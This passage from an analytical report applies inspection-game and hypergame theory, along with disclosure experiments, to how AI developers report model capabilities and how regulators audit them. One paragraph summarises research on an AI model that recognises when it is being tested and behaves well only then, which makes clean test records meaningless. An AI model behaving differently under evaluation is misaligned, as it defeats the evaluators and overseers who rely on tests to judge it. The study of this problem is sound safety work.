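A heavier fine can halve the number of audits without reducing concealment. Suppose the fine cuts a caught developer's payoff from 1 to −1. A summary then gives the developer 4 − 5*a*, which equals 3 − *a* at an audit rate of 1/4. The regulator's own payoffs have not changed, so it is still indifferent only if the developer conceals a third of the time. Because audits are rarer, a quarter of all documents now mislead the regulator, up from a sixth, and the developer's payoff rises to 2.75.

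*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same result in a game between an AI model that answers questions and another that audits the answers. Earlier work calls this effect the "paradox of penalties". The paper's review of that work reports that heavier punishment did reduce inspection in laboratory experiments, but that offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. The paradox is therefore better evidence that regulators may inspect less after raising fines than that fines have no effect on developers.

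Concealment does fall if auditing becomes cheaper. If an audit costs 0.5 instead of 1, catching concealment gives the regulator 2.5, and the regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing only when the developer reports fully five-sixths of the time. Funding audit staff and easier access to company records could therefore reduce concealment more than the same effort spent on raising fines.

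### Announcing the audit rate

A regulator that commits to an audit rate avoids the paradox. If it announces that it will audit slightly more than half of all reports, and the developer believes it, the developer's best reply is a full report. The regulator's payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5, the average of 3 when it trusts and 2 when it audits, and the developer still gets about 2.5. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this for a general class of such games and credits the original observation to Maschler in 1966. With commitment, the heavier fine also helps the regulator, because an announced rate just above 1/4 is enough to induce a full report and raises the regulator's payoff to about 2.75.

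The promise is hard to keep because, once every developer reports fully, each audit lowers the regulator's payoff by 1 and finds nothing. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose probability outsiders can verify. Such a device would be especially useful for frontier AI because major releases are few. If a regulator had promised to audit half of all releases but audited at most one of the last six, developers could not be sure it had broken its promise, since chance alone would produce that record 11 percent of the time.

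An announced rate of exactly 1/2 would leave the developer indifferent, so the regulator needs to announce a higher rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) builds in this caution by assuming that agents choose whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. It also lets the audit probability depend on what an agent reports and, in one version, on the whole distribution of reports. A regulator could likewise announce more frequent audits for reassuring reports, and even more frequent ones when an implausible share of all reports are reassuring.

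Commitment reduces flexibility. *Commitment versus Flexibility* studies offenders who act visibly and irreversibly before the enforcer chooses its response. Avenhaus and colleagues had dismissed this possibility because an offender cannot credibly commit to an illegal act. But a developer that publishes a model's weights without a report has acted visibly and irreversibly, and a regulator might then decide that enforcement is no longer worthwhile. Announcing an audit rate doesn't solve this problem, though an automatic penalty might.

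### What an audit must catch

So far an audit has always exposed a misleading summary. Now let it do so with probability *d*. An audit still costs any audited developer 1, whether or not it finds anything, so a developer whose summary survives an audit gets 3. Its expected payoff from a summary is

4 − *a* − 2*ad*,

compared with 3 − *a* from a full report. The cost of the audit cancels out, and full reporting requires

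*a* × *d* ≥ 1/2.

If *d* is below 1/2, even auditing every report is not enough. The heavier fine lowers the requirement to *a* × *d* ≥ 1/4.

| Chance that an audit catches a summary | Audit rate needed | Audit rate needed with the heavier fine | Share of summaries if the regulator cannot commit (original fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% | 42% |
| 60% | 83% | 42% | 56% |
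| 40% | none is enough | 63% | 100% |
| 20% | none is enough | none is enough | 100% |

The last column assumes that a failed audit leaves the regulator with a payoff of −1, since it has paid for the audit and is still misled. Weak audits catch less and also make auditing less worthwhile, so the developer conceals more often.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an agent that must justify its proposed actions to a checker. If the agent gains *V* from an undetected violation and loses *L* from a detected one, the overall chance of detection must be at least *V*/(*V* + *L*), leaving aside the cost of writing the report. That chance combines the probability of an audit with the probability that the audit succeeds. If an honest report costs more to write than a misleading one, the requirement rises. (The paper's own inequality has the signs of the two writing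 costs reversed, but the payoffs it starts from give this version.)

A regulator with a limited budget has to decide whether to audit many developers lightly or a few thoroughly. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* addresses this choice for two inspected parties. If each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should pick one party at random and put all its effort into that one. If each extra unit adds less, it should divide the effort between them. Suppose the regulator has one unit of effort and the chance of detection equals the square of the effort. Half a unit on each developer gives each a 25 percent chance of detection, while fully auditing one chosen by coin toss gives each a 50 percent chance. If the chance of detection instead equals the square root of the effort, dividing it gives each developer a 71 percent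 chance of detection, and the coin toss still gives 50 percent.

AI capability tests probably resemble the first case at small budgets. On AISI's simulated network attack, for example, several audits with small token budgets could all have missed what a single audit with a large budget would have found. The square-root case may fit better once the budget is large enough for scores to level off.

### The developer's belief about detection

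A developer decides what to report before it knows how an audit would turn out, so whether audits deter it depends only on what it believes *d* to be. If it believes that audits catch 80 percent of misleading summaries, an audit rate of 63 percent keeps it honest even if the true figure is 30 percent. If it believes that audits catch 40 percent, it will conceal even if the regulator audits every report and audits actually catch 80 percent.

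A regulator with good auditors therefore gains by demonstrating their skill, for example on cases where the right answer is already known. If the auditors are weak, the regulator benefits only while developers believe they are skilled. When every developer reports fully, there are no misleading summaries for the auditors to miss, so their weakness stays hidden. Both sides may also misjudge the payoffs in the matrix, and then each may be choosing its strategy for a different game.

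These results apply only to deliberate concealment. A higher audit rate does not change the report of a developer that has misread its own tests and believes the report is complete.

### Games built for AI

Economists and computer scientists have begun to build such games specifically for AI. Each game makes an assumption about who knows what the model can do, and this limits how far its results apply to frontier models.

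*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a company that must remove the influence of users' deleted data from a trained model. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so the company is tempted to do less. The auditor runs several independent tests and declares a violation if the model fails any of them, then fines the company and orders it to do the removal properly. Both players know the payoffs and how reliable the tests are, but only the company knows how thorough the removal was.

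The optimal amount of auditing can fall as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough removal more costly, so the company does less of it and its violations become easier to detect. Lin and colleagues say this is consistent with recent cuts to auditing in China, although a regulator could cut audits for many other reasons. They also prove that disclosed auditing, in which the auditor commits to an inspection policy, is more cost-effective for the auditor than undisclosed auditing, as in the matrix. The company in their analysis chooses its level of compliance, whereas a frontier developer may have to discover its model's capability through expensive and unreliable tests.

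*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting without an auditor, in which a company decides how long to give defenders early access to a new AI model before releasing it publicly. Defenders then race to find and patch software flaws before attackers find and exploit them. Giving both sides the same model at once does not help the defenders and can leave them worse off, because attackers have fewer steps to complete. Early access for defenders alone helps them, and the company weighs this benefit against the drawbacks of delaying the public release.

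Landolt and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate what the model in the game can do, such as the chance that it helps a defender produce a working patch in one round. They also assume that each side observes the other's progress, which they say overstates the defenders' strength. Early access remains the best choice across the panel's range of estimates, but the true values may lie outside that range because language models may share the same errors. The game also includes no check on what the company believes about its own model, so a company that honestly underestimates the model could choose too short a period of early access.

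*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which the strategic player is the AI model itself. Kovařík and colleagues claim only that some models may behave as if they reasoned strategically, not that models have desires or real understanding. In their example, an evaluator starts with a 50 percent probability that a coding assistant has harmful aims and gives it 1,000 tests. If a harmful model would misbehave in a fixed 1 percent of tasks, a clean record reduces that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a harmful model can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them, a clean record leaves the probability at 50 percent. In the inspection matrix, *d* is then zero for this kind of harm, so no audit rate helps, even if the developer and the evaluator are both honest.

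Bova and colleagues, whose formula for missed detections appeared earlier, assume that nobody observes the model's true level of danger and that whoever runs the tests, company or auditor, has no reason to hide the results. But their formula can still supply the missing detection rate *d* in the inspection game if an audit consists only of such tests. At the sensitivity of 2 used earlier, the tests catch a model half a unit above the threshold 63 percent of the time, so auditing 79 percent of the time is enough to deter concealment. If the model is less than about 0.35 units above the threshold, even auditing every time would not deter concealment at these payoffs. At 0.3 units, for example, the tests catch the model only 45 percent of the time.

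More sensitive tests near the threshold would narrow that gap. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing investment between tests close to the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that progress does not move entirely beyond what the tests can measure. They also warn that competition between developers can keep testing resources from building up, or stop anyone from acting on good estimates.

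### Objections

The matrix treats each report as the only one, but a developer normally releases a series of models, which can make honesty easier to enforce. If being caught leads to stricter scrutiny of later releases, and the developer values that loss at 2, the added scrutiny has the same effect as the heavier fine and lowers the required audit rate to 1/4. Repetition may also help a regulator keep its promise to audit, because skipping audits now could damage its credibility later. Agarwal and colleagues report that researchers still dispute how well the paradox of penalties holds in repeated games.

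Repeated releases create a new problem if the regulator has a fixed number of audits and developers can count them. In von Stengel's analysis of this case, an inspector with one audit for three releases, and a penalty equal to the gain from an undetected violation, should audit the first release with probability 25 percent, the second with 25 percent and the third with 50 percent. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the inspected party complies until the audit has been used, then violates on every remaining release. Deciding at random whether to audit each release, with no fixed total, avoids this, and von Stengel mentions an overall inspection frequency as a possible extension. In his model, the inspector doesn't need to know whether there were earlier undetected violations, as long as penalties are proportional to gains.

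Auditors also have interests of their own. Agarwal and colleagues give a formula for a separately rewarded auditor, in which the equilibrium rate of good behaviour is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

With a reward of 3, a cost of 1 and no penalty, the rate of honesty is two-thirds, the same as in the matrix. A reward of 10 raises it to 90 percent. No reward, however large, brings it to 100 percent, because an auditor that expects complete honesty has no reason to inspect. Other work in their review finds that rewarding inspectors can have counterintuitive effects, and that auditors in AI markets may have a declining incentive to stay vigilant.

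A regulator that would rather skip audits can still commit to them by hiring a separate auditor whose pay makes auditing worthwhile. However, the developer can then collude with the auditor. One solution, from work by Rahman, is to create violations deliberately from time to time and see whether the auditor reports them. A field trial in Gujarat tested whether changing how auditors are assigned and paid makes their reports more accurate.

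Perhaps the most serious practical objection is that nobody can measure the payoffs. No regulator knows whether trust is worth 3 to a developer and concealment 4. Whether the mixed equilibrium and the paradox of penalties exist depends only on the order of the payoffs, but the audit rate depends on their size. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) partly address this for inspectors who announce their procedures, by looking for simple statistical criteria for choosing a procedure when false alarms are possible. Kovařík and colleagues answer a similar complaint about simple models by pointing out that explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than hidden ones.

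A regulator unsure of the developer's payoffs should announce a higher audit rate than its best estimate requires, at least while audits are a small burden compared with the harm from being misled. Suppose an undetected summary in the matrix is worth 5 to the developer instead of 4. With perfect detection, the audit rate needed then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A regulator that announces 70 percent instead of 51 percent loses about 0.2 if the lower rate would have been enough, but gains about 1.3 if it would not.

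## Theory of misperception: when each side plays a different game

The inspection matrix gives an audit rate only if the developer and the regulator have the same matrix in mind. A regulator that thinks a model is harmless sees little point in an audit, and a developer that knows the model is dangerous may not realise that the regulator thinks otherwise. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015), in *Hypergame Theory*, credit Bennett with coining the term "hypergame" for such situations in 1977. A hypergame contains a different game for each party, which is the game that party believes everyone is playing.

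### One game for each party

Sasaki and Kijima (2008), in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, call the game that a party has in mind its subjective game. They define a hypergame as

*H* = (*N*, (*Gᵢ*)), with one subjective game *Gᵢ* = (*Nᵢ*, *Sᵢ*, *uᵢ*) for each party *i* in *N*.

Here *N* is the set of parties involved, and *Nᵢ* is the set that party *i* believes to be involved. *Sᵢ* contains the strategies that *i* thinks each of them has, and *uᵢ* the payoffs that *i* thinks each would get. A party can be wrong about all three. For example, a regulator might not know that a second company holds a copy of the model, might never have considered that a developer could use a model internally for months without releasing it, or might misjudge what the developer would gain from a quiet release.

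Kovach and colleagues sort hypergames into levels, according to what the parties know about each other's views:

- **Level 0:** Everyone sees the same game, as in the theory of inspection.
- **Level 1:** The games differ and nobody knows it. The developer thinks its model is above a capability threshold, the regulator thinks it is below, and each assumes that the other agrees.
- **Level 2:** At least one party knows that the games differ. The developer has read the regulator's public statements and sees that they underestimate the model.
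- **Level 3:** At least one party knows that another party knows. The regulator realises that the developer has noticed a difference between their views.

Deception requires at least level 2, because a player must notice the other's mistake before deliberately maintaining it. The levels could go on forever, but *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025, updated 2026) stops at level 3 because people seldom reason further than that.

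### How to solve a hypergame

At level 1, each party works out an equilibrium of its own subjective game and plays its part. The combination of these choices is a hyper Nash equilibrium. The choices may not fit together, so the result can surprise everyone. In an example from Sasaki and Kijima, a boy prefers boxing and a girl prefers a concert, but both would rather be together than apart. He wrongly believes she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly believes he has no interest in the concert. He therefore goes to the concert while she goes to the boxing match, which gives both reason to reconsider.

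Sasaki and Kijima define a stable hyper Nash equilibrium as a set of choices that is an equilibrium in every party's subjective game. Each party then sees the others do what it expected, so the play gives nobody a reason to revise a mistaken view. Trencsenyi and colleagues call this a "Hypergame Nash Equilibrium", which is easy to confuse with the weaker concept. The mistake can still end if news arrives from outside, or if a party is frustrated enough by the expected outcome to ask questions.

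One of their numerical examples fits a developer that can open or close its records and a regulator that can be cooperative or strict. On a scale from 1 to 4, both rate open records with a cooperative regulator 4 and closed records with a strict regulator 2. The developer wrongly believes that the regulator prefers to be strict whatever the developer does, so it keeps its records closed. The regulator responds by being strict, as the developer expected, and both stay with the outcome they rate 2.

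Sasaki and Kijima prove that if the parties are wrong only about each other's payoffs, any stable outcome would also be an equilibrium without the mistakes. In the records example, the closed-and-strict outcome is an equilibrium even when both sides know everything, though a worse one than open-and-cooperative.

Mistaken beliefs also matter when the parties choose at random. *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games* (Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima, 2007) models a traveller who may bring in more wine than the law allows and customs officers who may check. With correct beliefs, the traveller breaks the law 53 percent of the time and customs checks 12 percent of the time. If the traveller overestimates customs' cost of checking by 2 units, the traveller breaks the law 63 percent of the time.

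Customs still checks 12 percent of the time, as the traveller expects, so only customs, whose beliefs were correct, sees something unexpected. The same happens in the inspection matrix if the developer believes that an audit costs the regulator 2 instead of 1. The developer then conceals two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, while the regulator still audits half the time. The regulator notices the extra concealment, but the developer sees the audit rate it expected and so has no reason to correct its mistake.

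Sasaki and colleagues advise customs to make travellers think that checks are cheap, for instance by appearing determined to enforce the law. A regulator could follow this advice honestly by making audits cheaper and publicising the change, or dishonestly by pretending that audits are cheap. Either would reduce concealment for as long as developers believed that audits were cheap.

### A regulator that underestimates the model

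The next cases are illustrative and use invented payoffs, like the inspection matrix they build on. The developer's model is above the capability threshold, but the regulator is sure it is below. The regulator values a harmless model at one unit more than a well-reported dangerous one, so it expects a payoff of 4 if it trusts the developer's document and 3 if it pays for an audit.

| Developer sends | Regulator trusts: expected payoff | Regulator trusts: true payoff | Regulator audits: expected payoff | Regulator audits: true payoff |
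|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Misleading summary | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Trusting looks one unit better to the regulator whatever the developer sends, so it trusts. A developer that expects this gets 3 from a full report and 4 from a summary, so it sends the summary. The true payoffs are 4 for the developer and 0 for the regulator, but the regulator thinks it got 4. It believed the model was harmless and the summary looked complete, and nothing it observes contradicts that belief.

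The regulator can prefer trusting to auditing without being certain that the model is below the threshold. If it gives probability *p* to the model being above the threshold and expects a summary either way, trusting is worth 4(1 − *p*) and auditing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Trusting is better whenever *p* is below one-third, so a regulator that sees a 30 percent chance of a dangerous model would still not audit.

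How long the regulator's mistake lasts depends on what the developer believes about the regulator. A developer that knows its model is dangerous and assumes the regulator knows it too expects audits half the time, so it sends a full report two-thirds of the time. The first full report corrects the mistake if the regulator believes the report. In that case, the mistake remains after one release with probability 1/3 and after two with probability 1/9.

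A developer that has noticed the regulator's mistake first works out what the regulator will do in the regulator's own game, which is to trust, and then chooses its best reply. Sasaki (2014) extended this reasoning to any number of nested views. This developer sends a summary every time, so the regulator never receives a report that would correct its mistake.

A developer that shares the regulator's underestimate also sends a summary every time, because a short document saves effort and the developer sees nothing worth adding. In both subjective games, it is then an equilibrium for the developer to send a summary and the regulator to trust it, so the outcome is stable in Sasaki and Kijima's sense. But it is not an equilibrium of the true game, because a regulator that knew the truth would audit. Their theorem does not rule this out because it covers only mistakes about the other side's payoff,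 and the regulator is wrong about its own.

The regulator can protect itself by auditing occasionally even when it thinks an audit is a waste. Kovach and colleagues describe work by Gharesifard and Cortés on such "exploratory" actions, which can reduce misperception in repeated play. If the regulator audits a random 10 percent of documents, it expects to lose 0.1 per document. If audits always expose a misleading summary, the regulator has a 65 percent chance of discovering one within ten releases.

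### When an incident reveals the capability

Suppose someone uses the model to break into a hospital's network, an attack the regulator had thought impossible. The regulator learns that trusting the summary was worth 0. If both sides play the true matrix from then on, they move to its mixed equilibrium, in which the regulator audits half the time. The developer's average payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, and the regulator's rises from 0 to 2.

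How quickly the regulator reacts depends on whether it had given the dangerous case any probability before the incident. If it gave that case a probability of 10 percent, and such an incident is 20 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one, its estimate rises to 69 percent, well above the one-third at which it starts to audit. If it gave the dangerous case a probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero. The regulator then has to explain the incident away or replace its picture of the situation, and Bayes' rule does not determine which.

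The incident shows what the model can do but not what the developer knew. If the regulator concludes that the developer deceived it, it may also overestimate the developer's temptation to deceive. Suppose it now thinks an undetected summary is worth 5 to the developer, when the true figure is 4. It then audits two-thirds of the time, and a developer that notices this rate does best to report fully. The regulator's payoff is 2.33, compared with the 2 it would get with correct beliefs.

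This helpful mistake may not last. The regulator expects a third of the documents to be misleading, but its audits find none, so it has a reason to reconsider and perhaps to audit too little again.

### A regulator that overestimates the model

In the reverse case, the model is below the threshold, but the regulator is convinced that it is above. The developer knows that its model is harmless and assumes that the regulator knows it too. It believes the regulator would get 4 from trusting and 3 from auditing, so it expects the regulator to trust. It sends a short summary to save effort and expects a payoff of 4.

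The regulator believes it is playing the original inspection game, so it audits half the time. If the rules penalise an incomplete report even when the missing results are harmless, a developer that files one gets 4 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 2.5. A full report would also average 2.5, so being more open would not get the developer the payoff it expected.

From the developer's point of view, each audit lowers the regulator's payoff by one unit and gains it nothing. The developer might conclude that the regulator wants to hurt the company, or that it overestimates the model's capabilities. The audit rate fits both explanations. The developer can best distinguish them by offering convincing evidence of what the model can do and seeing whether the regulator then audits less, as it would if it were mistaken but not if it were hostile.

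Meanwhile, the regulator finds that every document it audits is incomplete, though it expected only a third of them to be. It may conclude that concealment is widespread and start auditing everything. The developer's payoff from a summary then falls to 1, and even a full report gives it only 2. Neither side is acting in bad faith, but each now has what looks like good evidence that the other is.

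Overestimation at least leads to audits, which can correct it. The earlier test misses a dangerous model 37 percent of the time. If a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model is dangerous, one test that finds no dangerous capability lowers its estimate to 27 percent. That is below the one-third threshold for ordering an audit rather than trusting a summary. A regulator that starts at 80 percent needs three independent tests with that result, which lower its estimate to 60, 35 and then 17 percent. A regulator that underestimates the model doesn't order the tests, so its mistake will probably last longer.

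### Telling deception from error

In the case where the regulator underestimates what a model can do, it receives the same summary from a developer that is deceiving it as from one that shares its mistake, so the summary is no evidence of deception. The regulator's next step should depend on which kind of developer it faces, because penalties can deter concealment but correcting an honest error requires better tests.

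One way to distinguish deliberate concealment from honest error is to announce more audits. A developer that conceals deliberately should switch to full reports once it expects audits to catch it more than half the time, while one that believes its summary is complete has no reason to change it. If the developer keeps submitting summaries, deception becomes less likely, though not by much if developers doubt the auditors' skill. A change is also ambiguous, because an honest developer that expects an audit might recheck its results and find its own mistake.

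A regulator can also learn from which results a developer leaves out. Suppose a developer ran 20 tests, five gave worrying results, and the summary omits exactly those five. If the developer had dropped five results at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 15,504. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation, but the developer may have sincerely thought the five tests were faulty. The regulator should then ask whether the developer repeated those tests and was equally suspicious of reassuring results.

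The best evidence of what a company believed is probably in records from before the summary. These can show who saw the worrying results, what they told the executives and how the company treated the model. A company that called its model harmless while restricting its engineers' access to it may not have believed what it told the regulator. But the engineers may have known something that the person who signed the summary did not.

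Records can also show that a developer withheld results on purpose while sincerely believing the model was safe. Che and Kartik's adviser, for example, hides evidence to prevent what it considers an overreaction. An investigator therefore has to establish separately whether the omission was deliberate and whether the developer believed its own conclusion.

### Is a hypergame only a Bayesian game in other words?

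Most economists would model different beliefs with a Bayesian game. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced this framework. Each party has several possible types, and a type consists of the party's payoffs and the probabilities it assigns to the other parties' types. These probabilities usually come from a common prior, but the mathematics also works without one, so it is unclear whether hypergames add anything.

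*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) proves that any simple (level-1) hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. If a party has overlooked another player, the rewritten game includes that player but gives it only one action, "non-participation". If a party has overlooked an action, the rewritten game includes it with a payoff of minus infinity for whoever takes it. The parties then differ only about payoffs, and each subjective game becomes a type in the Bayesian game.

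In the underestimation case at level 1, both the developer and the regulator have a "dangerous" type and a "harmless" type. Each type is certain that the other party's type matches its own. The real combination is a developer of the "dangerous" type and a regulator of the "harmless" type, and both give it zero probability. A common prior could produce these beliefs only if it also gave that combination zero probability.

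The rewritten game makes the same predictions. Sasaki and Kijima show that a set of actions is a hyper Nash equilibrium exactly when the real types take those actions in some equilibrium of the Bayesian game. Their 2016 paper, *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, obtains similar results for nested views, such as what the developer thinks the regulator thinks.

Sasaki and Kijima nevertheless defend hypergames as simpler to use and, in some cases, as a better description of a party that is unaware of something. One example is the regulator that has never considered internal use of an unreleased model. In the Bayesian version, the regulator has always known about this option but is certain that the developer would never choose it, because the result would be infinitely bad for the developer. If the developer does choose it, a real regulator would more likely realize that it had overlooked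 the option, and might conclude that internal use is quite profitable. But Sasaki and Kijima admit that a hypergame does not show whether a party is unaware of an action or has consciously ruled it out.

According to *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018), they also found that some solution concepts, such as stability under misperception, have no counterpart in the Bayesian version. That seems too strong for the stable equilibrium described above. If all parties agree on who is playing, that equilibrium corresponds to a Bayesian equilibrium in which every type of a party takes the same action. Someone working only with Bayesian games could find it but would have little reason to look for it.

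Teneketzis and Castanon (1987) approached the question from control theory in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*. They gave two players different models of the game and found that its properties differed from those of the corresponding Bayesian game.

The objection is largely right about a single round of play, where a hypergame is mainly a clearer way to write down who believes what. Hypergames are more useful for asking whether a mistake will last, but other theories also address that question.

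### Other theories of lasting mistakes

In Fudenberg and Levine's self-confirming equilibrium, each party's beliefs only have to fit what it observes. Summary and trust meet this condition even when the developer knows the truth, because the developer correctly expects trust and the regulator sees nothing that contradicts its belief. A stable hyper Nash equilibrium at level 1 would also require the outcome to be an equilibrium in the game as the developer sees it, which it isn't if the developer thinks the regulator knows the true payoffs. Self-confirming equilibrium therefore describes successful deception more directly.

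Esponda and Pouzo (2016) go further with Berk-Nash equilibrium, which allows beliefs that do not fit the evidence. Each party considers a limited set of explanations, settles on the one closest to what it observes, and chooses its best action given that explanation. Suppose a regulator thinks that incidents with a model must occur in either 1 or 5 percent of months, when the true rate is 10 percent. Over time it settles on 5 percent, the closer of the two, and continues to underestimate the danger despite plenty of evidence, because it never considers the true rate.

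| Theory | What a party's beliefs must fit | When summary and trust can occur or last |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper Nash equilibrium | Nothing that it observes | In one round, if the developer expects trust |
| Stable hyper Nash equilibrium | The other party's actions | Lasts if the developer shares the regulator's mistake |
| Bayesian game without a common prior | The other party's strategy, but not its real type | In one round, with no test of whether it lasts |
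| Self-confirming equilibrium | Everything it observes | Lasts until visible evidence contradicts the regulator |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | The evidence, as closely as its explanations allow | Can last despite some contrary evidence |

A regulator that has gone years without an incident may be in a self-confirming equilibrium, and a random audit could reveal its mistake. If it has seen several incidents and explained each one away, Berk-Nash equilibrium describes its situation better. In that case, more data of the same kind may not help, and the regulator needs someone to suggest an explanation it has not considered.

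### Where researchers have used hypergames

Early hypergame studies mostly explained past conflicts. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) examined decisions under misperception in the oil-shipping business, and other studies analysed wars, including the Falklands conflict. Bennett and colleagues later tried the method during an ongoing shipping crisis.

Trencsenyi and colleagues searched for work on hypergame theory in April 2026 and found 380 results, but only 49 used hypergames to guide the decisions of the parties in the model. Cybersecurity was the most active field, and many of its studies deal with defenders who mislead attackers, for example with decoy computers. Other studies cover robots, self-driving vehicles, wireless networks and language models that play guessing games. Nearly half of the 49 are purely theoretical, and a single group of collaborators wrote 11 of them.

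AI assurance is not among the fields in the survey, and there is no known published hypergame model of how developers disclose AI capabilities and regulators verify them. The customs game of Sasaki and colleagues is the closest match. The survey is weak evidence that no such model exists, because it excluded 74 papers that used hypergames only from an outside analyst's perspective, and a study of AI audits could easily take that perspective.

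Anyone who builds such a model has to decide what each party believed, and an analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a pair of subjective games in which that outcome was reasonable for everyone. A hypergame of a real dispute is more convincing if the analyst bases each party's game on documents from before the outcome, and if the same games also predict something the analyst did not use to build them.

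## Experiments on disclosure and auditing

Disclosure theory assumes that people draw the right conclusion when someone discloses nothing, and inspection theory assumes that people report differently when they expect to be checked. Economists can test both assumptions with paid volunteers or, at greater expense, with real factories and auditors. No frontier developer or AI regulator took part in the experiments described here, so applying the results to AI requires some inference.

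### Do people read silence as bad news?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unraveling argument in a simple game where a sender can disclose private information to a receiver or say nothing. Under this argument, nearly every sender should disclose if receivers assume the worst about silence. In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

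Jin and colleagues also asked senders and receivers about their beliefs, which helps show where the failure arose. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their stated beliefs, but without repeated feedback, many were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. Senders therefore seem to have understood the situation well, including that receivers would be too trusting.

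Too little scepticism can let some developers gain by staying silent, even when every developer has evidence, as in the earlier five-level example. A fully sceptical regulator infers level 5 from silence. Suppose instead that the regulator starts from the overall average of 3 and moves only a third of the way towards the true average of the silent group. In equilibrium, developers at levels 4 and 5 stay silent. Their true average is 4.5, but the regulator infers 3.5, so a developer at level 4 gains by hiding while one at level 3 still prefers to disclose. The regulator makes this mistake because it thinks too little about why a developer would stay silent, even though it has the right prior and has not ruled out any level.

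Feedback could restart the unraveling, because a regulator that had inferred an average level of 3.5 for silent developers would learn that the true average was 4.5. An experimenter can reveal the truth after every round, but a regulator of frontier models sees few releases and may never learn what a silent developer knew. However, officials may be more suspicious than volunteers because suspicion is part of their job.

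Evidence from food labels suggests that buyers outside the laboratory also do not fully treat missing information as bad news. In their review of earlier work, Erlei and colleagues report that sellers of good products use voluntary nutrition labels, that sellers of bad products often do not, and that demand shifts when labels become mandatory. If shoppers had already treated a missing label as bad news, they would have learned little from the mandatory labels and demand should have barely moved.

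The same review notes that published report cards on health-care providers influenced patients' choices but also led providers to be selective about risk. A developer that expects the public to judge it on a few published tests could likewise choose tests on which its model looks good.

### A market with bad AI systems in it

Erlei and colleagues also recruited 330 people online for an experiment on how buyers behave when some AI systems on a market are much worse than they look. Economists call such products lemons.

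Each participant made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, deciding whether to approve a loan, and judging whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, the participant could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 US cents, and participants learned after each decision whether the answer was right. The pool of systems changed every round, so nobody could find one good system and keep using it.

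A good system was right 90 percent of the time and a lemon 15 percent. (One sentence in the paper describes lemons as wrong 15 percent of the time, but the payoffs are consistent only with lemons being right 15 percent of the time.) Each system's accuracy score stood for its results on a test set, while a second rating, for data quality, indicated whether it would work outside the test. All the good systems and a third of the lemons had accuracy scores of about 90 percent, and the other lemons scored about 65 percent, so a low score always revealed a lemon but a high score alone could not confirm that a system was good.

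The researchers varied whether the pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and whether participants saw no information about the systems or only their accuracy scores. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. Another 30 faced nine lemons and saw both ratings, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

How much a high score is worth depends on how common lemons are. If λ is the share of lemons, Bayes' rule gives

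P(good system, given a high score) = (1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λ/3).

This is 87.5 percent with three lemons in the pool, 67 percent with six and 25 percent with nine. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would get about 55 percent of the answers right. If so, with six lemons, delegating is a good choice only when the scores are available.

| Lemons in the pool of ten | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a high-scoring system | Decisions delegated, with and without scores combined | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing scores |
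|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 33% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Showing the scores changed which systems people chose but had no significant effect on how often they delegated, although Erlei and colleagues had predicted that more disclosure would lead to more delegation. With three lemons, the extra 36 coins amount to slightly more than one additional correct answer in ten.

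They also conclude that people used the scores less well as lemons became more common. They report that the share of lemons among the chosen systems was 15 percentage points too high when the pool had six lemons and 55 points too high when it had nine. The second figure is hard to interpret because, with nine lemons, someone who always picked a high-scoring system would still get a lemon 75 percent of the time, so the excess over careful choice could be at most 25 points. Much of the apparent decline may occur because the scores are less informative when most high scorers are lemons.

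Full disclosure increased earnings the most, by 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no information at the same density. Participants still delegated only 58 percent of decisions to a system they could see was right 90 percent of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, or about five correct answers out of 30. The paper suggests as possible explanations overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI, but the experiment cannot separate their effects.

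How much a regulator should be reassured when a model fails a test of dangerous ability depends on how common dangerous models are, as does the meaning of a high score. If nine in ten models were dangerous, and a third of those failed the test along with all the safe ones, three-quarters of the models that failed would be dangerous.

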